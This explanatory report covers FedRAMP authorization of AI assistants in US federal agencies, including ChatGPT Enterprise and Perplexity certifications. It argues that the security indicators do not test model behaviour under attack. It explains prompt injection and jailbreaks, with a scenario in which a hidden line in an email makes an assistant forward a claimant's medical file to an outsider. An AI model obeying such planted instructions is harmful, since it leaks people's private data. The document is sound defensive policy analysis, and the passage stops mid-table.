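# Security evaluation of AI assistants in the US federal government: FedRAMP and adversarial testing

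## How agencies approve software, and what is different about an AI assistant

US federal agencies use commercial AI assistants to draft text, search documents, write code and answer questions from staff. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. These assistants are normally cloud services, which run the model on computers outside the agency, so the agency has to send government information there for the assistant to use it. Before an agency allows that, one of its senior officials must accept the security risk in a written decision called an authorization to operate (ATO). Much of the evidence behind that decision comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs FedRAMP so that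 one security assessment of a cloud service can serve many agencies.

Since October 2026, federal documents have used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), saying that the old term undersells the technology. The legal definition did not change, and some departments still use both terms (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

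### From the agency head to the signature

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the head of each agency must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that misuse of the agency's information could cause. The U.S. Code section *Federal agency responsibilities* extends this duty to systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so an agency that gives its data to OpenAI or Microsoft is still responsible for protecting it. Senior officials must assess the risk, reduce it to "an acceptable level" at reasonable cost, and test their safeguards at least once a year. Because the law allows some risk, someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

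The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section lists three properties that information security protects. Confidentiality means only people with a right to information can see it. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means authorised users can reach it when they need it. At a benefits agency, a leaked medical file would be a failure of confidentiality, an altered payment amount a failure of integrity, and a claims system outage a failure of availability.

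Agencies measure the harm on a scale set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. For each of the three properties, an agency asks how much damage a failure would do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which practitioners call FIPS 199, defines low impact as a "limited adverse effect" on the agency's operations or assets, or on individuals. Moderate impact means serious harm, and high impact means severe or catastrophic harm. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings. An assistant that searches benefit claims might rate low on availability, since staff can go back to searching by hand, and moderate on confidentiality; the agency would then treat it as a moderate system.

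The impact level guides the choice of security controls, which are safeguards that someone can check. NIST catalogues them in Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53). For example, AC-6 limits users and programs to the access they need for their work, AU-2 covers the events a system should log, SI-10 covers checks on input, and CA-8 covers penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break in. NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general, and has since begun to draft sets of adjustments for AI, called control overlays.

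Fifty agencies that want the same cloud service could each run these checks from scratch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, created FedRAMP in December 2011 to avoid this repetition, and Congress wrote the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. The current policy is OMB memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, by the office's then director (Young, 2024). The memorandum reports that agencies had reused the authorizations of over 300 cloud offerings, hundreds of times in all. FedRAMP authorizations are now called certifications. In its current definitions, FedRAMP (2026) grades them from Class A (minimal assurance) to Class D (significant assurance), and a newer route, FedRAMP 20x, has providers show measured outcomes, the Key Security Indicators,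 while the older route relies mainly on documented plans.

Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* section, an agency must presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own ATO. Young's memorandum applies this presumption only to uses at or below the impact level of the FedRAMP certification, and only while the provider keeps up its continuous monitoring. The presumption does not hold if the agency head determines that the agency has a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package covers, or if the agency finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient" and records its reasons. These provisions lapse in December 2027 unless Congress extends them.

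For the certification, FedRAMP's director decides how much risk is acceptable in a service that carries the FedRAMP label, which, as Young stressed, is not an endorsement of the product. For the ATO, the agency's authorizing official decides how much risk is acceptable for that agency, given its data and users. Officials at a weather service and an immigration agency can read the same package and reasonably reach different conclusions.

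An independent assessor does much of the checking. The provider hires this firm from those FedRAMP recognises, and the firm verifies that the required safeguards exist and work, both for the initial certification and then typically every year. FedRAMP itself is the final assessor. Older documents call these firms third-party assessment organisations (3PAOs). FedRAMP dropped the name partly because the same firms also sell advice to other providers, and customers confused the two services. Assessors work from FedRAMP's requirements, so if none covers whether a model obeys instructions in a hostile email, even a careful assessor can complete the assessment without checking this.

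Some uses of an AI assistant are outside FedRAMP and never reach an assessor. Classified systems are excluded. For unclassified systems, coverage depends on how the agency uses the service, which only the agency can judge. FedRAMP's scope guidance, which still quotes Young's memorandum, excludes public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok when staff give them only public or non-sensitive information. It includes services that search an agency's internal documents and email. A coding assistant is covered when it works on a private code repository but not when it works on public code, which FedRAMP compares to an advanced form of web search.

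### What an assistant is made of

An AI assistant consists of a language model and other parts, most of them ordinary software. The model is a very large set of numbers that a vendor has fitted to text. It takes a sequence of text and calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The software usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

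Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency asks an assistant which of the day's emails need a reply. Several things happen before an answer appears:

1. The software checks the caseworker's user account and its permissions.
2. It loads the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the vendor and sometimes the agency, which might cover tone, forbidden topics and the agency's name.
3. It adds descriptions of the available tools (search the mailbox, open a file, send a message), and then the caseworker's question.
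4. The model's first output is a request to use a tool, here the mailbox search. Ordinary code carries out the search, usually with the caseworker's own permissions, and pastes the emails into the sequence. A similar search can fetch passages from the agency's document store.
5. The model runs again on the longer sequence and writes the answer, while the software records the exchange in a log.

Standard controls suit most of these parts. An assessor can check whether the login requires a second factor, and whether the provider encrypts stored conversations and keeps each agency's files separate. The caseworker's question and any uploaded files count as "federal customer data" under FedRAMP's definitions. The provider's own metadata and telemetry do not, so an agency worried about what its usage patterns reveal has to address that in its contract.

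The model itself is harder to fit into this process because it receives the system prompt, the question and the emails as a single sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, and vendors train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a passage from a retrieved document. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part of the text, but does not prevent it from doing so.

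Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into the boxes of a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database no longer ran the data as commands. A language model has no separate channel for data. It is useful because it can follow instructions in ordinary prose, and an email from a stranger can contain instructions in the same form. Designers can still limit the damage with controls outside the model, such as code that blocks a message from being sent until the user clicks to approve it.

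### Attacks that arrive as text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant, perhaps to override the system prompt or make the model reveal it. In the indirect form, the text is in something the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, an outsider could send the benefits agency an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages about a certain claimant to an outside address. When the caseworker asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model reads the hidden line too. The attack can work without the attacker logging in or the caseworker making a mistake. There may be no bug in the usual sense either, since the mailbox search and the mail tool both worked as their programmers intended.

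A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its vendor trained it to refuse, such as working malware. People often use the term interchangeably with direct prompt injection, and one input can be both. But an injection overrides the instructions of whoever built or is using the product, rather than the vendor's restrictions on content.

Data leakage means that an assistant discloses information to someone with no right to it. This can happen with or without an attack. Many organisations have folders that are open to far more staff than anyone intended, and they stayed private only because nobody went looking. An assistant with a good search tool searches everything the user's account can reach, including those folders.

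The harm an AI assistant can do depends largely on its tools. A model that only answers questions can mislead its reader or reveal information it was given. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions with tools, can also send messages, delete files or run code, and it may take dozens of steps before a person looks at the result.

Some of these outcomes clearly fit the legal concept of security. Forwarding a claimant's file breaches confidentiality, and quietly changing a payment record breaches integrity. A jailbreak fits less well, because a user who gets a chatbot to produce malware may not have disclosed or altered any government data. FISMA's definition of an "incident" includes violations of acceptable use policies, so it is broad enough to cover a jailbreak. FedRAMP's category of reportable incidents is narrower and covers only those that affect, or probably will affect, the confidentiality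 or integrity of federal customer data.

The scope rule for coding assistants also doesn't fully account for indirect injection. Strangers can often contribute to public code, so they could plant instructions in it. If the assistant can change files as well as read them, a planted instruction could alter software the agency relies on, a risk that the comparison to a search engine leaves out. The rule still makes sense as a test of confidentiality, because an assistant working on public code has no secrets to reveal.

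### Penetration tests and adversarial tests

Red teaming is an old practice in security, but the term has changed meaning in AI. Young allowed, but did not require, "intensive, expert-led" red-team assessments at any stage of a FedRAMP authorization, and used NIST's definition of a red team as a group that imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Among AI developers, red teaming more often means adversarial testing of a model, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, leak data or follow an attacker's instructions. A provider can therefore truthfully report a red-team exercise even if nobody sent the model a hostile document.

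| | Penetration test | Adversarial testing of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Networks, servers, application code, accounts, staff | The model's behaviour, ideally inside the finished product with its documents and tools |
| Method | Look for flaws and exploit them; try to deceive staff | Write or generate many hostile prompts, emails and web pages, and record what the model does |
| Pass criterion | No serious flaw remains open | The attack success rate stays below a level that somebody has chosen |
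| Repeatability | An exploit generally works until the provider fixes the flaw | An attack may work once and fail the next time; a new version of the model can change the rate |

In practice, penetration tests and model tests differ most in their pass criteria. A penetration tester who gets in through an unpatched server writes down the route, the provider patches the server, and the tester tries the same route again. Testers of a model have to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 5 of 500 hostile emails get the assistant to forward a file, the rate is 1%.

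Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Even a perfect score on 300 attempts doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would get through them without a failure about one time in twenty. These figures hold only for the kinds of attack in the test, and a determined attacker will study the product and try something else.

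Penetration tests have a similar limit, since a clean report shows only that one team found no way in during the time it had. The two methods can also overlap, because a penetration tester may well attack the assistant as part of the application. But a repaired flaw in ordinary software tends to stay repaired, while an assistant trained further against one prompt injection may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. A vendor can also replace the model without changing the product's name. Young wanted FedRAMP to let providers deploy changes at their own pace, without advance approval for each one. That is sensible for security patches, because delay leaves a vulnerability open. But when the change is a new model, the results of earlier adversarial tests may no longer apply.

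The presumption of adequacy covers the assessment in the package. If the assessor never tested the model with a hostile document, the authorizing official has no result to presume adequate. The official can insist on more testing, restrict the assistant's tools and data, or sign and accept a risk that nobody has measured. For ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok alike, the choice depends on what an agency can learn from the assistant's certification about its behaviour under attack.

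## What FedRAMP's 2026 rules examine in an assistant

FedRAMP's requirements are now in one rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. FedRAMP (2026) released it on 24 June 2026 and has updated it several times since. New applicants on the 20x route have had to follow the rules since July. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for new applicants on the older route and for providers that already hold a certification, although current holders can wait until their first independent assessment after that date. FedRAMP plans to keep the rules valid until the end of 2028.

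FedRAMP calls the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. It will stop granting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027, so any assistant submitted later will have to use the 20x route.

### From written controls to measured outcomes

A Rev5 provider documents how it meets each of a long list of SP 800-53 controls, while a 20x provider works from Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of an outcome. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* describes the new rules as a move from long narratives to plain statements, with providers largely expected to choose and justify their own methods. Providers on both routes now keep a Security Decision Record, which replaces the System Security Plan. By FedRAMP's definition, it also covers the reasons for each decision, the risk that remains for customers and the assessor's findings.

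FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers to show that their security measures work, as well as describe them. In its firewall example, the provider first shows that a rule to block certain traffic exists, then that the firewall blocks that traffic. Assessors must check both at a technical level, and FedRAMP tells them not to rely on documents or screenshots alone. For an assistant, a provider might have to demonstrate that a search by one agency returns nothing from another agency's files, whereas a written description of the separation would once have been enough.

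The four certification classes differ mostly in how much of this evidence the provider must produce. For Class A, FedRAMP (2026) accepts a recent assessment under another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common private-sector audit of a company's controls. The provider must address only seven indicators, which don't include least privilege, and an independent FedRAMP assessment is optional.

Classes B, C and D require an independent assessment every year. On the 20x route, a Class C provider must run at least two automated checks on each indicator and supply six months of results. A Class D provider needs four checks and 18 months of results. For Class B, FedRAMP recommends one check but does not require it. A new service with no history can be certified if its provider can collect the results and agrees to do so. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services for FedRAMP, notes that the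 rules contain no official table equating these classes with the old Low, Moderate and High levels, although they correspond in practice.

All three classes use the same list of indicators. An agency that requires Class D instead of Class C therefore gets more evidence for each indicator, but no extra indicators about how the model behaves.

A provider on Rev5's agency path needs a signed ATO from a sponsoring agency before it can apply, so at least one authorizing official has considered a real use of the service before FedRAMP reviews it. Under 20x, FedRAMP certifies the service directly, and the first agency to adopt it may have no earlier agency decision to consult.

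### The 46 indicators

As of 3 December 2026, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has 46 indicators, five of them optional, in ten themes.

| Theme | Number | What the provider must show | Where it applies in an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | Training works, including for developers and staff in high-risk roles | The people who build and run the product |
| Change management | 4 | Changes leave a log, go through automated tests and come from version-controlled copies | New code, new settings, a new model |
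| Cloud native architecture | 8 | Networks are restricted, privileges defined and the attack surface small | The servers that run the model and its tools |
| Identity and access management | 6 | Logins resist phishing, and accounts have only the access they need | Staff logins, and the accounts that connectors use |
| Incident response | 3 | Procedures work, and the provider learns from past incidents | Any breach of the service |
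| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | Logs are central, hard to tamper with and regularly read | Questions, searches and actions, if the provider chooses to log them |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | The provider knows what it runs, builds software securely and accepts reports of flaws | The parts list, and reports from outside researchers |
| Recovery planning | 4 | Backups and recovery plans meet stated targets | Stored conversations and documents |
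| Supply chain risk | 2 | The provider tracks risks in what it buys from others | Software libraries, and models from other companies |
| Service configuration | 8 | Data is encrypted, secrets change regularly and files are intact | Stored data, access keys, the model's files |

The indicators are very short statements. One of the logging indicators reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." The indicator on testing changes is "Persistent testing and validation of changes throughout deployment is automated." The least-privilege indicator requires a provider to ensure that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". FedRAMP defines "persistently" as repeating in frequent cycles, which can include gaps, so a provider may review its logs in batches.

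None of the 46 mentions AI, a prompt or a language model. FedRAMP's definitions mention generative AI only in a note on evidence, which bars providers from using a generative model's output as a factual record of a system's state. For example, a company can't use a chatbot's statement that the firewall is on as evidence that it is.

Despite the missing words, the indicators still cover the model, because FedRAMP recommends that providers apply every indicator to every part of the service within the assessment scope. The wording is general enough to fit a model, a database or a payroll program. A careful provider could explain well how each indicator applies to its model, but a less careful one could treat the model as one more file on a server without contradicting the wording.

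### Which parts of an assistant are in scope

The provider decides what the assessor examines, but FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires it to include every information resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Handle" covers anything one can do with information, and "information resource" covers staff and policies as well as code. Schellman welcomes this approach as giving providers authority over scoping, after stakeholders failed to agree on an earlier draft of the boundary guidance. The test has no AI-specific wording, so applying it to an assistant takes some interpretation.

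The model's weights, the numbers it uses to process every question and document, are in scope if the provider runs the model itself. An assessor can then ask who can replace the weights and whether a cryptographic check confirms that the installed file is the one the provider intended. These checks would expose a tampered model, but not a weakness the model already had when its developer finished training it.

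A system prompt written by the provider works like a configuration setting. It can affect what the assistant discloses, so it falls under the second half of the test. Standing instructions written by an agency are probably federal customer data, because that term covers any content an agency supplies. If so, the provider must keep them confidential and intact, and the agency is responsible for their quality.

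The retrieval store, where the service keeps agency documents for the model to search, is the most clearly in scope because it exists to hold federal data. Connectors, the code that links an assistant to a mailbox or file system, are in scope when they run on the provider's servers. Software that the provider delivers separately for an agency to install on its own computers is generally out of scope. FedRAMP's examples include "agents", meaning small installed programs, not AI agents. A desktop app or browser extension that passes text to the assistant could therefore go unassessed. FedRAMP's April 2025 draft, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, stated that cloud components communicating with such software were still in scope if they met the general test.

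Many assistants send the user's question to a model run by another company. FedRAMP treats that model as a third-party information resource if it isn't entirely within the scope of the assistant's provider. The provider must document how it uses and configures the model, why it needs it, and which measures reduce the possible harm to federal data. The 2025 draft was stricter. It would have required the assessment to cover every relevant aspect of an outside service, unless the service had its own FedRAMP certification, in which case the assessment would have covered only its configuration and use.

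Since 2 November 2026, agencies have at least been able to see these dependencies in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public list of certified services. Each product's page shows its third-party resources, how the product uses each one, and which are certified.

### Where penetration testing fits

The penetration testing control, CA-8, has two additions, CA-8(1) for independent testers and CA-8(2) for red-team exercises. FedRAMP lists related controls for nearly all of its indicators, and it revised most of those lists on 13 October 2026. None of the lists includes CA-8 or its additions.

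This is partly because FedRAMP reorganized its requirements. While preparing the 2026 rules, it removed ten indicators from an earlier set, including one for vulnerability detection and response, and turned them into separate certification rules. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, now covers penetration testing. It requires providers to look for weaknesses using "appropriate techniques such as" scanning, bug bounties, penetration testing and several more. Since October, FedRAMP has listed CA-8 and both additions as controls related to this rule.

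A 20x provider must detect vulnerabilities, and its assessor must check each year that it does, but the words "such as" make penetration testing only one of many example methods. Under Rev5, the yearly assessment must include penetration testing for Class B, and both independent penetration testing and red-team exercises for Classes C and D. Revision 5 added the red-team requirement to the existing penetration test in May 2023, according to Schellman's *Recommendations For Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024). Once Rev5 closes to new applicants, new services will fall under the looser 20x wording.

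Neither route tells testers to attack a language model. For a sense of what FedRAMP has traditionally expected, the best guide is the penetration test guidance from FedRAMP (2022), published five months before ChatGPT. It has six mandatory attack vectors, which are routes an attacker might take:

- from outside, by deceiving the provider's own staff;
- from the internet into the cloud service;
- from a customer's account into the provider's management systems;
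- from one customer's account into another's;
- from a mobile app into the service;
- from software on a user's computer into the service.

Several of these routes would be useful for testing an assistant. For example, a tester on the fourth route could try to make the assistant retrieve another agency's documents. Assessors could also add attack vectors, and an authorizing official could ask for more tests. The guidance therefore always allowed a prompt injection test, but an assessor or official had to think of adding one.

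The first route comes closest to indirect prompt injection. The assessor sends phishing emails to the provider's administrators and other staff with access to the system, and the provider deliberately lets the emails through its spam filters. According to the guidance, "The intent is to test user compliance, not email security". The assessor then counts how many people clicked and how many entered a password.

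A test for prompt injection could follow nearly the same plan. Testers would let hostile emails past the filters, have the assistant read them, and count how often it follows their instructions. FedRAMP already has experience with a test that produces a rate. But under its guidance, the emails go to the provider's employees, while an assistant reads mail for the agency's employees, who aren't part of that test.

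### A hidden instruction in the mailbox

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworker uses an assistant that has a 20x Class C certification and whose provider meets every indicator. The assistant can search the caseworker's mailbox, open attachments and send messages. An outsider's email contains a hidden instruction to forward a claimant's latest medical report to an outside address, and the model reads it while summarising the morning's mail.

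Least privilege limits how much the attacker can get. FedRAMP applies it to "non-user accounts and services" as well as to people, so a connector with standing access to every mailbox in the agency should fail the assessment. If the assistant has only the caseworker's permissions, the attacker can't reach a colleague's claims. But the caseworker needs to read medical reports and send email, so the assistant may do both, and every step of the theft is within its permissions. Requiring the caseworker to approve each message would probably stop this attack if they read the request before clicking, but the indicator doesn't specify that safeguard, so an assistant without it can still pass.

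Logs help investigators after an incident. The provider must keep a list of the events it records, store the logs centrally and review them. A good log would show that the assistant opened the attachment and sent it out at 9:14. AU-10, one of the controls now related to the logging indicators, calls for proof of who performed an action, including when a "process acting on behalf of an individual" did it. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* applies AU-10 to sending data, among other actions. That proof would establish that the assistant, not the caseworker, sent the report. To find out why, investigators would also need the text that the model read, but no indicator requires the provider to keep it. A reviewer who sees only the action would find a caseworker's account forwarding a file, which is routine.

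Input validation is the weakest of the four defences here, although it looks like the natural one. The control, SI-10, requires software to check that its input has the expected form. That check would reject a malformed address or a database command in a date field, but the hidden line passes because it is an ordinary English sentence in an ordinary email. A provider could strip out invisible text, or add a second model that screens emails for instructions, and present either as its way of meeting SI-10. However, FedRAMP sets no minimum success rate for such a filter, and the attacker can rewrite the sentence until it gets through.

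SI-10 is also rather marginal in the rules. FedRAMP links it to three indicators, on attack surface, network traffic and secure software development, but none of them mentions input. Rev5 doesn't require it for Class B. The network traffic indicator could help if the hidden line told the assistant to put the report's contents into a web address and open it, because limits on outbound connections might block the request. Those limits wouldn't stop an email sent through the agency's normal mail server.

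Testing changes could reveal that a new model is easier to hijack before a hostile email reaches it. The provider must automate these tests, and a test set containing a few hundred hostile emails would show whether the new model follows their instructions more often than the old one did. But FedRAMP lets the provider choose what the test set contains. A set that checks only whether logins work and pages load also satisfies the indicator, and it would pass a new model that was much easier to hijack. FedRAMP's separate rules on significant changes determine whether a change of model needs a fresh assessment.

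In this example, the provider has done everything the indicators require, but the report can still leave the agency. The required measures limit the loss to one claimant's file from one mailbox and provide a log entry to start the investigation.

### The case for general controls

That smaller loss is the best argument for FedRAMP's approach. Nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction, so it makes sense to assume that some will work and to limit the damage they can do. Least privilege, network limits and logs help do this whichever model the provider uses and however the attacker words the message. They also stay useful longer than a mandatory set of prompt injection tests would. Tests written in June 2026 would soon be out of date, and vendors could train their models to pass them without making the models much safer against other attacks.

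FedRAMP's rules can also apply to AI assistants where they don't mention AI. They define a vulnerability as any attribute of software, hardware or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails seems to fit that definition, so a provider that knew of the problem would have to track and address it like any other vulnerability. But the provider has to look for the problem first, and it largely chooses where to look.

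A second argument is that each agency should judge a model's behaviour for itself. In its 2025 draft on assessment scope, FedRAMP described agency officials as "entirely responsible for reviewing and authorizing the operation of cloud services" in their own setting. FedRAMP can't know which tools an agency will switch on, so a single judgement of a model's behaviour could be too harsh for one office and too lenient for another. Agencies' responsibility continues after the ATO. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), in the May 2026 preview of the rules, required them to read each of a provider's regular reports and consider how changes to the service affected the risk they had accepted.

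This argument is sound about responsibility, but an official also needs evidence to decide on. The provider is the natural source, since it can test its model far more cheaply than each agency could. Yet FedRAMP discourages agencies from asking for much beyond the standard package. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), part of the same preview, told agencies not to request extra vulnerability information unless the agency head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need". The agency then had to notify FedRAMP of the request.

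The restriction fits FedRAMP's purpose of avoiding repeated checks, but it works best when the standard package already contains what most agencies need, as it mostly does for ordinary cloud software. For an assistant that reads outside email, nearly every agency would want to know how often hostile messages succeed, and a shared assessment could measure this once for all of them. Requiring providers to run such a test and report the rate to agencies, with no pass mark, would inform the authorizing official's decision without dictating it.

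### Perplexity, the first full Class C certification

In early November 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that an AI assistant, Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform, was the first service with a Class C certification that fully complied with the Consolidated Rules. Perplexity's search engine answers questions in prose and cites its sources. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can use the platform. In May, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* page still listed it at Class B, with one agency authorization.

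At that point, Will counted seven 20x certifications at Class A and 12 pilot certifications at Class B, one of them for Google's Gemini for Government. About 14 products, including ChatGPT, had pilot certifications at Class C, earned before the Consolidated Rules came out. No product yet had a full 20x certification at Class B, or any 20x certification at Class D, for which FedRAMP had proposed pilot requirements only in October. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, and Anthropic was among the applicants.

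For Perplexity's certification, an independent assessor has checked the company's access controls, encryption, logging and recovery plans, and automated checks must keep producing results on every indicator. An agency worried about a stolen laptop or a badly configured server has good reason to rely on the certification.

The indicators barely cover two other features of the product. It searches the live web, so its model reads pages that anyone can write, and a hostile page could contain the same kind of hidden line as the email to the caseworker. The product may also depend on several models, since a Perplexity executive called it a "multi-model AI platform" when GSA (2025) announced its deal with the company. If other companies run some of those models, Perplexity has to document them as third-party resources. One model may also follow instructions on a hostile page that another would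 ignore.

Officials who want the details have to ask Perplexity for the certification package. If the testers tried hostile web pages on each model, the package could include the results, but FedRAMP's rules did not require such tests for certification.

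## ChatGPT Enterprise: authorisation under FedRAMP 20x and changes of model

Until 2026, an agency that wanted to use OpenAI's models on internal data usually got them through another company's cloud, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its own FedRAMP certification. The two companies typically had to work with cloud providers that had already passed a review, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) named Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the hosts. FedScoop also reported that agencies could connect their own software to Claude through Google Cloud or Amazon's Bedrock service.

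### What a hosted model inherits

A system inherits a security control when the platform it runs on already provides that control. A 2025 Microsoft guide for agencies describes how this works for OpenAI's models. Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for government customers, offers the models through a service with FedRAMP High authorisation. Assessors have already examined the data centres, networks and storage that hold the model and the agency's questions, so the agency doesn't have to check them again.

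Other controls are only partly inherited. Azure can keep traffic on private networks, encrypt stored data with keys the agency manages and require a second factor at login, but the agency has to turn these settings on and keep them on. Anything the agency builds around the model, such as a search tool for benefit claims, needs its own review.

The cloud host's certification doesn't establish how the model behaves. Microsoft's guide matches its products to controls for access, logging, encryption and monitoring, and doesn't mention adversarial testing. An agency could replace a hosted model with one that follows hidden instructions ten times as often, and the cloud's certification would stay the same.

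OpenAI also sold a product for this arrangement, ChatGPT Gov, which an agency installs and manages in its own Azure environment. When *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* presented the product, OpenAI was still seeking FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, which it runs itself. The announcement reported more than 90,000 users in federal, state and local government since 2024.

### The priority queue for AI assistants

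On 12 August 2025, the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, wrote to the FedRAMP Board. According to GSA, the council "urgently requested" priority for AI assistants. The board backed the idea in an electronic vote. On 18 August, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". A service had to meet five criteria:

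1. Offer the features that large organisations need: a single login, access rights set by role, real-time analytics, and automatic opening and closing of user accounts through a standard called SCIM.
2. "Guarantee data separation and protection". If a model trains on a customer's data, what it learns must stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
3. "Establish demand from at least five CFO Act agencies", a group of 24 major departments and agencies, or have a specific recommendation from the CIO Council.
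4. "Be available for government use via the GSA Multiple Award Schedule program", GSA's catalogue of standing contracts.
5. Be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization "within two months of acceptance for prioritization".

Of the five criteria, the account features and the data guarantee concern security, while those on demand and contracts show only that agencies want the product and can buy it. None covers how the model behaves under attack, so a provider could enter the queue without any test results on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

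Meeting these criteria only placed a provider in a queue, and the provider still had to meet the submission requirements of the first 20x pilot. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that pilot focused almost entirely on the Key Security Indicators, to show that automated checks could work. Neither the queue criteria nor the pilot was designed to test how easily an outsider could hijack an assistant.

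Stephen Ehikian, GSA's deputy administrator at the time, said the pilot cut authorization from months to a few weeks and gave "a deeper understanding" of companies' security choices. GSA also acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

### From the queue to Moderate

FedRAMP made ChatGPT Enterprise its first prioritised service on 2 September 2025, according to its changelog, and began the review that month. Priority status removed the need for a sponsoring agency. This mattered to OpenAI because the administration had largely closed the US Agency for International Development, which OpenAI had earlier approached about helping with the process.

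OpenAI planned to complete the Low authorization by early November but missed the date. The most likely reason is the government shutdown, which stopped FedRAMP from meeting with providers between 1 October and mid-November. FedRAMP also had a backlog and had finished only 13 of the pilot's 26 reviews by the end of September.

In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected three prioritised AI services to reach the Low level in January, and planned to act as the assessor for the first time. One advantage of this plan is that FedRAMP, unlike an outside firm, does not depend on the provider for its fee. However, FedRAMP had also promised these providers extra help before submission and support afterwards "to encourage adoption". The same office would therefore help the companies, check their security and promote the result.

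The FedRAMP Marketplace dates ChatGPT's certification to 9 January 2026, a little over four months after it joined the queue. That date almost certainly refers to the Low certification, because the Moderate one came in the spring. Press reports conflict with this date. On 19 February, Fast Company's source described the Low approvals as still to come. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) put a first certification in January 2025, but that was the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, and ChatGPT Enterprise hadn't yet entered the queue. The Marketplace date is more reliable because it comes from the official record.

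Medical files at the benefits agency rate moderate on confidentiality, so an authorizing official there couldn't have presumed a Low package adequate for an assistant that reads claims.

FedRAMP tested its Moderate requirements in a second pilot, from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026, which was open to AI services it had prioritised. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April, for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The FedRAMP Marketplace now lists the service with a Class C pilot certification.

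### The evidence behind the certification

OpenAI says its work for the certification consisted of implementing the Key Security Indicators, collecting and validating evidence, and going through rounds of review. Agencies can read the resulting package in OpenAI's online Trust Portal after asking the company for access. The package covers the assessment scope, the supported features, the division of security duties between OpenAI and its customers, and the supporting evidence.

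An official can use this package to check who has administrator access or which features the assessment covered. It was largely up to the people who prepared and reviewed the package whether to include tests with hostile documents. In a review of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) noted that assessors "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". They had even less guidance on testing a language model than on testing ordinary controls.

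The Marketplace entry shows one agency authorization for ChatGPT. According to Will, FedRAMP has said that agencies use pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this. An official therefore can't tell from the entry how many other officials have examined the package or what conditions they set.

### When a provider changes its service

A certification rests on an assessment made at one point in time, but the provider keeps changing the service. Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider had to request permission for a significant change. It also had to give 30 days' notice, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

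FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) gave all providers an alternative process in February, under which most changes require notification rather than permission. FedRAMP argued that the old process was one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their products. It wanted agencies to get "the latest capabilities without undue delay", but added that the new process still required strict change management.

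A significant change is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts most of these changes into three categories. A change to the certification class of the whole service falls outside them and needs a new assessment.

| Category | What it covers | Notice to agencies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
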